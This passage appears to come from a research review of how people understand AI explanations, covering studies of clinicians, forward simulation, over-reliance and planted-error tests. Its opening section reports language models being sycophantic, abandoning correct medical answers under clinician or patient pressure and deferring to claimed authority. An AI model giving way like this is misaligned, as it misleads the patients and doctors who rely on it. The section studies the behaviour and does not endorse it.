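A language model can use an expert's reason without anyone converting it into rules. It can also be sycophantic, giving way to please the user. Sycophancy is one possible reason Claude sometimes revised without improving in the sessions with chemists. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often models abandon correct answers under pressure.

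*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 308 medical questions with five possible answers each. GPT-4o first answered alone and got 216 right. A scripted clinician then told it that it was wrong and named another answer. In some conditions the message also gave the clinician's professional standing, a reason, or both. The reason was the explanation supplied with the question if the correction was right, or a plausible argument GPT-4o had written on request if the correction was wrong.

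| What came with the clinician's answer | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Professional standing | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| A reason | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Both | 38.7% | 97.8% |

GPT-4o was clearly responding to the reasons, since it rarely changed its answer without one. It was also much more likely to accept a valid reason than a fabricated one, though the two rates come from different questions and the reasons had different authors. Still, it abandoned nearly a third of its correct answers when given a fabricated reason.

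The clinician's rank affected how well a valid reason worked. In a related test, GPT-4o corrected 58.0 per cent of its wrong answers when a medical student gave the reasons, and 89.8 per cent when a specialist gave the same reasons. Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, did 4.2 points worse when a medical student supplied the correct answer than when it had no advice.

The number of physicians who disagreed mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 2.8 per cent of its correct answers when one physician disagreed without giving a reason or an alternative, and 39.8 per cent when three physicians disagreed unanimously. This may be reasonable rather than sycophantic, because agreement among three doctors who reached their view independently is real evidence, and a careful human colleague would reconsider too. But the model cannot have understood the physicians' reasons, because they gave none.

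In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models and 500 medical questions. When a user contradicted a correct answer with a false claim, the models gave way 9.0 per cent of the time if the user claimed to be a physician and 5.1 per cent if the user was a layperson. Adjusted for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving way were 2.62 times as high for users who claimed to be physicians. Rates ranged from 0.4 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, which also judged all the replies, to 14.1 per cent for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Even with the verified answer in their instructions, the models gave way 6.3 per cent of the time.

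Here, fabricated support instead made the models less likely to abandon correct answers. They abandoned 8.7 per cent of them when the user cited nothing and 5.7 per cent when the user cited several invented guidelines. Perhaps an invented source gives a model something specific to challenge, while an argument about the patient's own symptoms is harder to dismiss. In their written reasoning, the models examined the fake evidence more closely when it came after they had answered, which fits this explanation.

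Patients can change a model's diagnosis without offering any evidence. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, had a language model play patients who insisted on a wrong diagnosis but described no new symptoms. On average, nine models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2 per cent of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7 per cent when the patient's diagnosis was close to the right one, and never when the disease was invented.

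### When giving way helps

A count of abandoned answers leaves out the wrong answers that a model repairs under the same pressure. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both in four small models by replying to every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model then repairs, and *k* the share of right ones that it abandons, accuracy changes by

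(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

One model, Qwen3-4B, initially got 66.0 per cent of answers right. When it had room for a full reply, it corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right ones, a net gain of 5.7 percentage points. When Lee cut its replies off after 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers, and its overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points. A short limit can therefore make a model look more sycophantic than it is.

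The same arithmetic shows how often a doctor's objections must be right for a model to benefit from them. At GPT-4o's rates when the clinician gave a reason, the break-even point is 31.2 / (31.2 + 93.5), or 25 per cent. The junior residents in the Singapore mammography study were right in 33 per cent of their disagreements with the machine. If GPT-4o's rates carried over to mammograms, which nobody has shown, a model given the residents' reasons would improve on balance but still adopt many of their mistakes.

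Training a model to resist pressure can make it worse at accepting good corrections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers under pressure. On fact-checking questions, the share of correct answers it abandoned fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when shown real evidence fell by 53.7 points. Testing the model only with wrong corrections would have shown the improvement but missed the harm.

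### Other cases and wrong corrections

Suppose a machine proposes treating a molecule with a strong base, and a chemist objects that the base will break the molecule's ester group. The experimenter then asks the machine about other molecules with esters. In a separate conversation, the chemist falsely objects that the base will break an ordinary ether. Four kinds of machine would respond differently.

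| Machine | The molecule under discussion | Other molecules with esters | After the false objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only its answer | Corrected | No better | Gives way, but only for that molecule |
| Takes in any reason | Corrected | Better | Gives way, and gets other ethers wrong too |
| Takes in reasons and checks them | Corrected | Better | Keeps its answer |
| Never changes | Still wrong | No better | Keeps its answer |

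A machine that accepts any reason the chemist gives, and faithfully applies even a false one, has in a sense understood the chemist perfectly. PEIRS was close to this. A machine that gives way to a wrong correction may therefore still have understood the reason, and the experimenter has to ask it about other ethers to find out. Molecules with neither group are also useful, because a machine that has only learned to avoid strong bases will avoid them even where they would work.

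The machine might also learn from the corrected answer alone, as people learn from examples without an explanation. To measure the effect of the reason, the experimenter can give one copy of the machine the corrected answer with the reason and another copy only the corrected answer, then compare their scores on new cases. The reason should be something the machine doesn't already know, such as a fault in one laboratory's equipment. A language model has probably read about esters, so the chemist's objection may only remind it of them. The experimenter also has to present the new cases in the same conversation as the correction, unless the model has some way of storing corrections.

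The existing experiments each cover only one part of this test. The drug-design networks improved on new molecules, but nobody gave them false chemistry. The language-model experiments included wrong corrections, but they repeated the same question afterwards, so they don't show whether fixing one answer would have helped with the next patient.

The wording of a reply is a poor substitute for either part. OLMo-2 7B, another model Lee tested, opened 80 per cent of its replies by conceding to the user, but abandoned only 19.7 per cent of its right answers. When a model holds its position, the reasons it gives are more informative. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives three points out of five to a model that keeps its answer without explaining why the user is wrong, and reserves the top score for one that explains its disagreement without becoming rigid.

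Scripted objections may also differ from real ones. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), a language model playing the user objected to 21.1 per cent of an assistant's disagreements when the assistant was right and 48.8 per cent when it was wrong. For real users, the figures were 19.3 and 23.8 per cent, so their objections were a much weaker sign that the assistant had made a mistake. The real users were not experts correcting a machine in their own field. To test how a machine responds to experts, an experimenter would do better to collect right and wrong objections from experts at work and replay them to the machine.

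## Can people predict what the machine will do, and do they know whether they can?

A chemist can check whether a machine has learned from a correction by testing it on new molecules. Forward simulation tests the person instead. An experimenter shows someone a new case and asks them to predict the machine's answer. The prediction is correct if it matches the machine's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

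### Two forms of the question

The chest X-ray system can supply an example. In its decision tree, a probability of air-space opacification above one half is enough for a verdict of Covid, whatever the other findings are. A forward-simulation question might be:

> A new X-ray has a 0.7 probability of opacification and a 0.9 probability of an enlarged heart. Will the machine label it "Covid" or "not Covid"?

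The answer is "Covid". Someone who remembers only that an enlarged heart was among the machine's reasons for "not Covid" could easily get this wrong.

The counterfactual form starts from a case where the person already knows the machine's answer, and changes one feature:

> The machine gave this X-ray a 0.1 probability of opacification and classified it as "not Covid". How would it have classified the X-ray if that probability had been 0.7 and everything else had stayed the same?

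The answer is again "Covid". Changing a single feature is useful because findings tend to occur together. If opacification usually comes with fluid around the lungs, a radiologist who wrongly thinks the machine relies on the fluid will still predict its verdict on most ordinary X-rays. Asking the radiologist to predict the verdict when only the opacification changes exposes the mistake.

Experts can do well on either form without reading any explanations by giving their own answer and assuming the machine's will match, as the physician did with the blood readings. A radiologist who always diagnosed correctly would have predicted about 97 per cent of the X-ray system's diagnoses on its full test set.

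The most informative cases are those where the machine makes a mistake or departs from usual practice, such as when a chess program plays a sound but unfashionable move. In the blood example, these are the ten patients with readings from 51 to 60, where the physician predicts none of the machine's answers and the technician predicts all of them. A test of 20 patients picked at random would include two such cases on average, and about one test in eight would include none, so an experimenter has to pick them deliberately. The experimenter also has to mix them with ordinary cases, because if the machine were wrong every time, people could learn to predict its answers by giving the opposite of their own diagnosis.

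### An experiment without prior knowledge

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by inventing a subject that nobody could already know. They showed people wavy lines, each made of 200 points, and asked whether an AI would put each line in class A or class B. Every line contained a stretch of 30 points with an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B). The rest of the line rose and fell by similar amounts, so the important stretch was hard to spot.

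The explanation was a coloured band marking the part of the line that the AI had supposedly used. It showed people where to look but not whether they would find a peak or a valley, so it didn't give the answer away. For some participants the band covered the right stretch, apart from a little noise. For the others, Baer and colleagues shifted it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped the right stretch. There was no real AI, and the experimenters fixed its answers in advance, so they knew exactly how correct each explanation was.

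They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and assigned each to one level of correctness. Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 training lines and learned its answer after each prediction. Participants then predicted its answers for 20 test lines, still with the coloured band but without feedback. Guessing would get half of them right.

| Correctness of the explanations | People | Mean accuracy on the test | People who described the right rule |
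|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower when explanations were 70 or 55 per cent correct than when they were 100 per cent correct. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, since the data are compatible with no loss and with a loss of nearly 15 percentage points. Accuracy did not detectably drop between 70 and 55 per cent, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of ten points or more. They interpret this as a threshold between 100 and 70 per cent, below which further errors in the explanation make little difference.

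Scores may simply decline steadily until they reach chance, which would look much the same as a threshold. They fell by similar amounts, 6.6 and 8.1 points, in the two steps down to 70 per cent correct explanations. At 70 per cent, people were already within five points of guessing, so their scores could hardly fall further. Testing levels between 70 and 100 per cent would be needed to distinguish a steady decline from a threshold.

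The averages also conceal a split between people who could predict the machine reliably and people who could not. With fully correct explanations of a rule that can be stated in one sentence, 23 of the 51 graduates predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many of the others did little better than guess. When the explanations were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 15. Worse explanations seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the machine, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

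### Good predictions and the wrong rule

After the test, Baer and colleagues asked everyone what pattern the AI used. Of the 23 good predictors in the group with fully correct explanations, 12 described the peaks and valleys, 9 described something else (such as the line's overall trend), and 2 gave no pattern.

Luck can't explain the 11 who predicted well without naming the rule. A person who guesses has about a 0.6 per cent chance of getting 16 or more right out of 20, so a group of 51 guessers would include even one such person less than a third of the time. The 11 had learned something. Perhaps they recognized the right shapes but couldn't describe them, as some players of the Island Game improved without being able to say why. They may also have followed a different rule that usually gave the same answer, which counterfactual questions could have revealed.

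The reverse was less common with correct explanations, where 12 of the 14 people who described the right rule also predicted well. At 85 per cent correctness only 8 of 17 did, which makes sense if they knew what to look for but the band was pointing slightly to one side of it. (A brief mention of "peaks" was enough to count as the right rule, so a few of the 17 may have known less than it seems.)

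The experiment didn't test whether people can predict the machine's mistakes, because the simulated AI never made any. Anyone who learned to classify the lines correctly could also predict the machine's answers. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the machine's correctness and the explanation's correctness separately, so that an accurate explanation could reveal a faulty rule. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it compares better explanations with worse ones but doesn't measure the effect of having an explanation at all.

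### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand is much easier than testing them. In the same experiment, 59 per cent of people with fully correct explanations agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 40 per cent of those whose explanations were 70 per cent correct and 37 per cent of those whose explanations were 55 per cent correct. About 38 people in the two lower groups said they understood, but none of them predicted more than 15 of the 20 answers.

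Participants rated the explanations on five such statements. Averaged over the four groups, no rating had a correlation above 0.24 with prediction accuracy, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations were higher when the explanations were fully correct, from 0.28 to 0.43, but this came mainly from participants who predicted well. Among those who predicted badly, the ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy.

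Psychologists had found a similar problem with everyday objects. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They then explained step by step how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

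One proposed cause is that people who can name the parts of a device mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. An explanation that lists the reasons for a machine's output could easily produce the same mistake. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested this with a program that estimated the risk that borrowers would default on a loan. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests. Each entry was shaded red or blue according to how much it raised or lowered the estimate. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's estimated risk by seven percentage points from a starting value of 32 per cent.

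The test had eight questions. Six were forward simulations, in which people placed a new borrower's estimated risk in one of five bands, from 0–20 to 81–100 per cent. In the other two, they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest estimate. Forty volunteers from a university mailing list took the test with a moderator present, and 107 people took it online. Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage.

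| After | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the estimates without explanations | (stage omitted) | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the program works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised people's confidence, but on average the volunteers answered only 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online participants 2.66, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. By the end, 63 per cent of the volunteers and 72 per cent of the online participants rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

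*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of experiments with users, reports that asking people to apply their understanding consistently makes them rate it lower. The ratings in the table don't quite fit this. Answering the questions did not lower any group's average rating, and writing an explanation made no significant difference online. The online participants lowered their ratings only after learning how many questions they had got wrong, as almost anyone would. The clearest sign of the illusion is that the moderated group's ratings dropped after they wrote an explanation, before anyone had told them anything about their performance.

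The test was also rather strict. Chromik and colleagues had told participants that a 4 meant understanding which features mattered more than others, and a person could know that and still choose a neighbouring risk band. On average, participants' answers were about one band off, compared with 1.7 for guessing, so they had learned something about the program but not enough to predict it.

### Explanations with nothing in them

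If people feel that they understand simply because they received an explanation, an empty one might produce the same feeling. Psychologists call such explanations placebic. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested them on 189 members of the American public, who had to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. The right answers came from an online calculator.

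When the best age to file was 70, participants given a placebic explanation were told that filing at 70 produced the most benefits in the long run. Those given an "actionable" explanation were told that this person had a long lifespan and should therefore file later to get higher monthly payments. Only the actionable explanation can help with the next case. Participants practised on ten cases with placebic explanations, actionable ones or none, and then did ten more without help.

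Participants' choices in the test were off by 2.87 years on average with no explanations, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.52 with actionable ones. Actionable explanations were clearly better than placebic ones (p = .0025), which were no better than none. Yet the two groups who received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

This is strong evidence against using satisfaction to measure understanding, but weaker evidence about people's sense of having understood. The satisfaction score included statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", and a person can enjoy something without learning from it. Shymanski and colleagues also asked whether the explanations had helped people understand the cases. The two groups' answers were not clearly different, but they were not shown to be the same either. People who rated the explanations as more helpful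 tended to make smaller errors (the correlation between rating and error was −0.32). Asking people about their understanding may therefore be useful, as long as nobody relies on their answers alone.

### Facts, predictions and people's own words

The format of a test also affects how much people seem to understand. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, used three formats in one questionnaire. They tested 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers on a dashboard they had built to show whether a program that recommends job vacancies treats groups of people fairly.

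- Fact questions asked what a term meant, such as an "impact ratio" of 0.75. (It means that a group gets a vacancy recommended at 75 per cent of the rate of the most favoured group.)
- Simulation questions asked what the dashboard would show. One was counterfactual: if a group's "balance" changed from 1.3 to −20 per cent and nothing else changed, what would happen to its fairness score of 77 per cent? It would fall, because a balance of zero is ideal.
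- Articulation questions asked for an explanation in the person's own words, such as what an overall fairness score of 78 per cent meant and how the dashboard arrived at it.

People answered questions about the impact ratio in two formats, so the results can be compared. Before using the dashboard for their tasks, 40 of the 70 people (57 per cent) picked the right meaning from four options and "I don't know". They then had to explain the term, with the options still in view. Of the 40 who had picked the right meaning, 16 scored zero for their explanation and only 18 got full marks.

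Some of the 40 presumably guessed. If everyone who picked a wrong option was guessing, about nine others would have guessed right, leaving 31 people, or 44 per cent, who knew the answer. That is close to the 41 per cent who got full marks for their own explanation, so multiple choice overstated understanding by roughly as much as guessing would predict. Recognizing a good answer is also easier than producing one, but guessing alone could account for the gap.

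Conversely, of the 30 people who did not pick the right option, 11 got full marks for their explanation. The marking scheme gave credit for knowing that the ratio compared groups with the most privileged group, which a person can know without being able to interpret a value of 0.75. So even two questions about the same term tested partly different knowledge, and neither can safely replace the other.

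Multiple choice can also hide a mistake if every option assumes that the explanation is enough to answer the question. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, explained an AI's credit scores with a chart of how much each feature had added to or taken from one applicant's score. Suppose the chart shows that the number of loans lowered the score, and a question asks whether the score would go up or down if the applicant had more loans. The chart can't settle this, because it describes only the effect of the current number. Several people they interviewed answered anyway, reasoning that a feature with a negative effect must be too low and should increase.

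In an online experiment, 316 mostly non-technical people could answer "cannot tell from this explanation". Those who had only the chart correctly answered 67.6 per cent of the questions that could be answered from it, but chose "cannot tell" for only 28.7 per cent of the rest. With a curve showing how the score would change as one feature varied, that figure was 16.4 per cent. "Cannot tell" was the right answer to six questions in ten, and people used to ordinary tests may have been reluctant to choose it so often. But *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) had already found that people read general rules into explanations of single cases, and read conclusions about single cases into general explanations. A test with questions only about what an explanation shows would miss these errors.

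Training can partly correct the habit. Some participants first practised with a chatbot that told them when the explanation could not answer a question and then gave them another explanation that could. On the later test, without the chatbot, they recognized 65.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions about the chart and 60.6 per cent of those about the curve.

Asking people to explain in their own words what a machine did leaves the least room for guessing, but someone has to score the answers. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, asked 16 people to "explain what the agent did and why" after an AI had worked on a spreadsheet for them. They counted how often each person mentioned a step, a mechanism, a formula, an error or a specific cell or value. People averaged 4.38 such mentions when the AI had paused after each step to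 explain itself, and 2.94 when it had done everything at once (p = .015).

This kind of count favors people who talk more, and those who had just read an explanation of each step had more phrases to repeat. Verheyden and colleagues took off half a point for incorrect statements on some questions, which reduces the benefit of repeating phrases. People would find it even harder to fake an explanation of a case the machine had not explained.

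### Experts and the public

Almost all of these results come from studies of the public. The participants in the experiments with wavy lines, loans, pensions and credit scores were volunteers or people recruited online, and the experimenters chose tasks or people so that expertise would matter little. Twelve of the 16 spreadsheet users were graduate students, and the rest worked in financial analytics.

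The human-resources employees, who come closest to experts, did not differ significantly from the job seekers on any measure of understanding, though with 35 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Across both groups, how well people felt they understood correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26) and more strongly with how familiar they already felt with fairness measures (0.51). If that holds for other professions, the people most familiar with an explanation's vocabulary will tend to be the most confident that they understand it, whether or not they do.

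Experts might do better. Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that ratings are more informative when they come from people who know the subject, though they did not test this themselves. However, *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices. The hiring study doesn't settle the question, because its professionals knew about recruitment but the questions were about statistics. A radiologist reading a machine's reasons about lungs would know the subject better, but nobody in these studies asked a radiologist to predict the machine's next verdict.

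## Do experts notice when a machine's explanation is wrong?

Practising doctors have taken part in several experiments of another kind, in which the machine is sometimes wrong and its explanation can reveal the error. Suppose a machine diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and its explanation shows that it relied on the patient's bones instead of the lungs. A doctor who understands this should stop following the machine for that patient. In a planted-error test, the experimenters create the fault themselves, so they know where it is.

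A good doctor may recognize a wrong diagnosis without reading the machine's explanation, so rejecting the diagnosis doesn't show that the doctor noticed a flaw in the explanation. The experimenter therefore gives the same faulty advice to another group without explanations, and checks whether the group with explanations follows it less often. The experiment also needs to include some sound advice, because people who had just become suspicious of the machine would reject both good and bad advice.

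Sometimes the explanation accurately reports a bad reason, as with the bones. Sometimes it makes false claims about the patient. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, studied false claims, and named the four ways in which a diagnosis and its explanation can combine:

| | Explanation contains many errors | Explanation is mostly accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis wrong** | Revealing | Misleading |
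| **Diagnosis right** | Confusing | Convincing |

A doctor can understand every word of a misleading explanation and still follow it to a wrong diagnosis. A planted error therefore tests understanding only if the doctor could detect the error from the explanation.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran such a test, published in *JAMA* in 2023, on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they assessed three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that two cases came without a model, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

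Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that Jabbour and colleagues had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. They randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heat map of the X-ray with each prediction. The other 231 saw only the predictions. The biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

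Without a model, participants were right in 73 per cent of their assessments. Adding the reported changes to this baseline gives the following accuracies.

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 75.9% | 77.4% | 1.5 points |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% | 2.2 points |

The biased models lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points among clinicians without heat maps, mainly because these clinicians diagnosed conditions that the patients did not have. Clinicians could have avoided the loss by ignoring the model, so heat maps that everyone understood and acted on should have recovered about 11 points, but the heat maps in the study recovered only 2.2. That gain may have had little to do with exposing the bias, because the heat maps helped almost as much when the model was sound.

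Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faulty explanations to be obvious and had expected participants to notice them. To do so, a clinician had to look at the heat map, know that the highlighted areas were what the model had used, and recognize that bones were a poor reason for the diagnosis. The accuracy figures don't show which of these steps failed. The last is hard because older people do get pneumonia more often, and a clinician might have taken signs of age in the bones for a sensible clue.

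A different type of explanation might have worked better. A heat map shows which parts of an image the model relied on but not what it concluded from them, much like the coloured bands in Baer and colleagues' experiment. The bias would be harder to miss in an explanation such as "Pneumonia, because the patient is over 80". The participants were also answering an online survey, and may have spent less time on each case than they would on a real patient. Radiologists might have learned more from the heat maps. The trial is good evidence that heat maps do not protect clinicians like these from a biased model, but weaker evidence that the clinicians could not have understood the model's reasons.

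### Reasons in plain language

Written explanations do not reliably help experts notice a machine's errors. Kayser and colleagues tested 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists. Each participant judged a machine's findings on 80 chest X-rays, 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The machine was right about 70 per cent of the time. The written explanations led to significant over-reliance, meaning that participants followed the machine when it was wrong. Adding a heat map reduced this. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another experiment in which explanations written by a language model made physicians agree with its diagnoses more often, although the explanations contained substantial errors.

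*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 101 American radiologists in which more detailed reasoning looked better. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and scans. One group worked without a model. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The experimenters left GPT-4's own errors in the advice and added none.

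Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who had no model, and 7.2 points higher than those who received a single diagnosis (p = .04). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 only partly support this.

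| Form of advice | GPT-4's wrong diagnoses (of 20) | Share of wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5 | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 7 | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 30.4% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.) Step-by-step reasoning did much better than the list, but no better than a diagnosis with almost no explanation. Part of its advantage in accuracy came from GPT-4 making fewer mistakes when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally good or bad in all three forms.

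When the machine's diagnosis was right but its step-by-step reasoning contained errors, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 94.0 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent when the reasoning was sound. This is little evidence of whether they understood the reasoning. They may have missed the errors, but a radiologist who already knew the right diagnosis would also have had no reason to abandon it because of a flawed explanation.

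Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. The *JAMA* trial left open whether better-prepared clinicians would do better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, recruited 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the experimenters planted errors in the advice for three cases. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who had unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

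This gap probably overstates the harm done by the errors, because the comparison group had good advice on the same three cases. A group with no model would have shown how well the physicians could do alone. On the other hand, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, and the rest could not have been misled by it.

### Birdwatchers

Experts should be better at resisting a bad explanation. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) with 136 people, most of whom knew something about birds. Based on a short identification test, they classed 83 participants as experts and 53 as non-experts. For each of 12 photographs, participants named the species, saw a machine's answer and its explanation, and could then change their own answer.

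Each participant saw three birds for each combination of right or wrong answer and right or wrong explanation, so half of the machine's answers were right. Some participants received a written description of the bird's features, which counted as wrong if it did not fit the species the machine had named. Others received the three most similar photographs from the machine's training data, which counted as wrong if at least two showed a species other than the one the machine had named.

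Non-experts were less accurate when the machine's explanations were wrong. With its help they identified 48.8 per cent of the birds when the written descriptions were right and 42.9 per cent when they were wrong. When the explanations were photographs, the figures were 49.3 and 36.7 per cent. On their own they had identified only 6 to 8 per cent, so nearly all their correct answers came from the machine, and a wrong explanation could lower their accuracy by making them doubt a right answer. Experts did better than the machine, which was right 50 per cent of the time, even when its explanations were wrong. Correct explanations also made less difference to how often experts accepted the machine's right answers than to how often non-experts did.

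But convincing support for a wrong answer often misled the experts. When the machine was wrong and all three photographs showed the species it had named, experts who had started with the right answer kept it only 29 per cent of the time. They kept it 57 per cent of the time when the photographs did not match the machine's answer. Because only the mismatched photographs revealed the error, the experts were responding to the explanations much as people who understood them would.

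The result calls for some caution because in some of the mismatched cases all three photographs showed the bird's true species. Experts who had already named that species would have seen their answer confirmed, whatever they thought of the machine's explanation. When the explanations were written descriptions, their correctness did not significantly affect how often experts kept a correct answer.

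### Catching the error without the explanation

Doctors can also be very good at stopping bad advice without paying much attention to the reasons given for it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. The physicians prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI, along with four types of explanation. Two of the six recommendations were for dangerously high or low doses.

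The physicians stopped 83 per cent of the dangerous recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. They either stopped or asked for a senior opinion on 92 per cent of the dangerous ones. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the physicians, who glanced at dangerous recommendations 37 per cent more often than at safe ones. They did not pay more attention to the explanations, or look back more often at the patient's chart or monitor, when a recommendation was dangerous.

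The physicians probably recognized the doses as dangerous from what they already knew, since they had just chosen doses themselves. That is reassuring for patients, at least when the error is extreme. But the 83 per cent figure is almost worthless as a test of whether the physicians understood the explanations, because someone who had never looked at them could have achieved it.

### Deference, haste and blame

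The main objection to planted-error tests is that following bad advice is similarly ambiguous. An expert may understand the explanation, see what is wrong with it and follow the machine anyway. In the Michigan trial, clinicians who saw no heat maps scored 11.3 points lower with the biased models. Misunderstanding an explanation can't have caused that drop, because they never saw one. Something else made them follow the model, and it could have affected the clinicians with heat maps too.

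Experts may defer to the machine. In the mammogram experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, the machine's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. An expert who has just seen a machine get ten cases right may reasonably suspect that it has detected something they missed, even if its explanation looks weak.

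People may also accept advice they distrust because checking it takes effort. In a pilot study mostly of nurses, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The study suggests that people may accept a recommendation because it seems plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to check. A doctor in a busy clinic has more reason to accept advice without checking it than a volunteer with no time limit.

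Fear of blame could also discourage doctors from overriding a machine, since they may have to justify the decision if the machine turns out to be right. Experiments with imaginary patients are poorly suited to measuring this effect because the doctors can't be sued for their decisions.

Baer and colleagues raise a version of this objection against Morrison and colleagues' experiment and two similar ones. All three experiments measured how accurate people's decisions were with the machine's help, so wrong explanations may have changed how much people relied on the machine without changing how well they understood it. Recording people's decisions and attitudes alongside their accuracy would help to distinguish reliance from understanding, but *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of the medical research, found only five studies that did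 so.

### Asking for the reason before the decision

An experimenter can separate most of these possibilities by adding two questions to the test:

1. The expert gives a sealed answer.
2. The expert sees the machine's prediction and explanation, and states what the machine based its prediction on.
3. The expert judges whether that is a good reason in this case.
4. The expert makes a final decision.

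Suppose the machine wrongly diagnoses pneumonia because the patient is over 80, and the doctor's sealed answer was heart failure.

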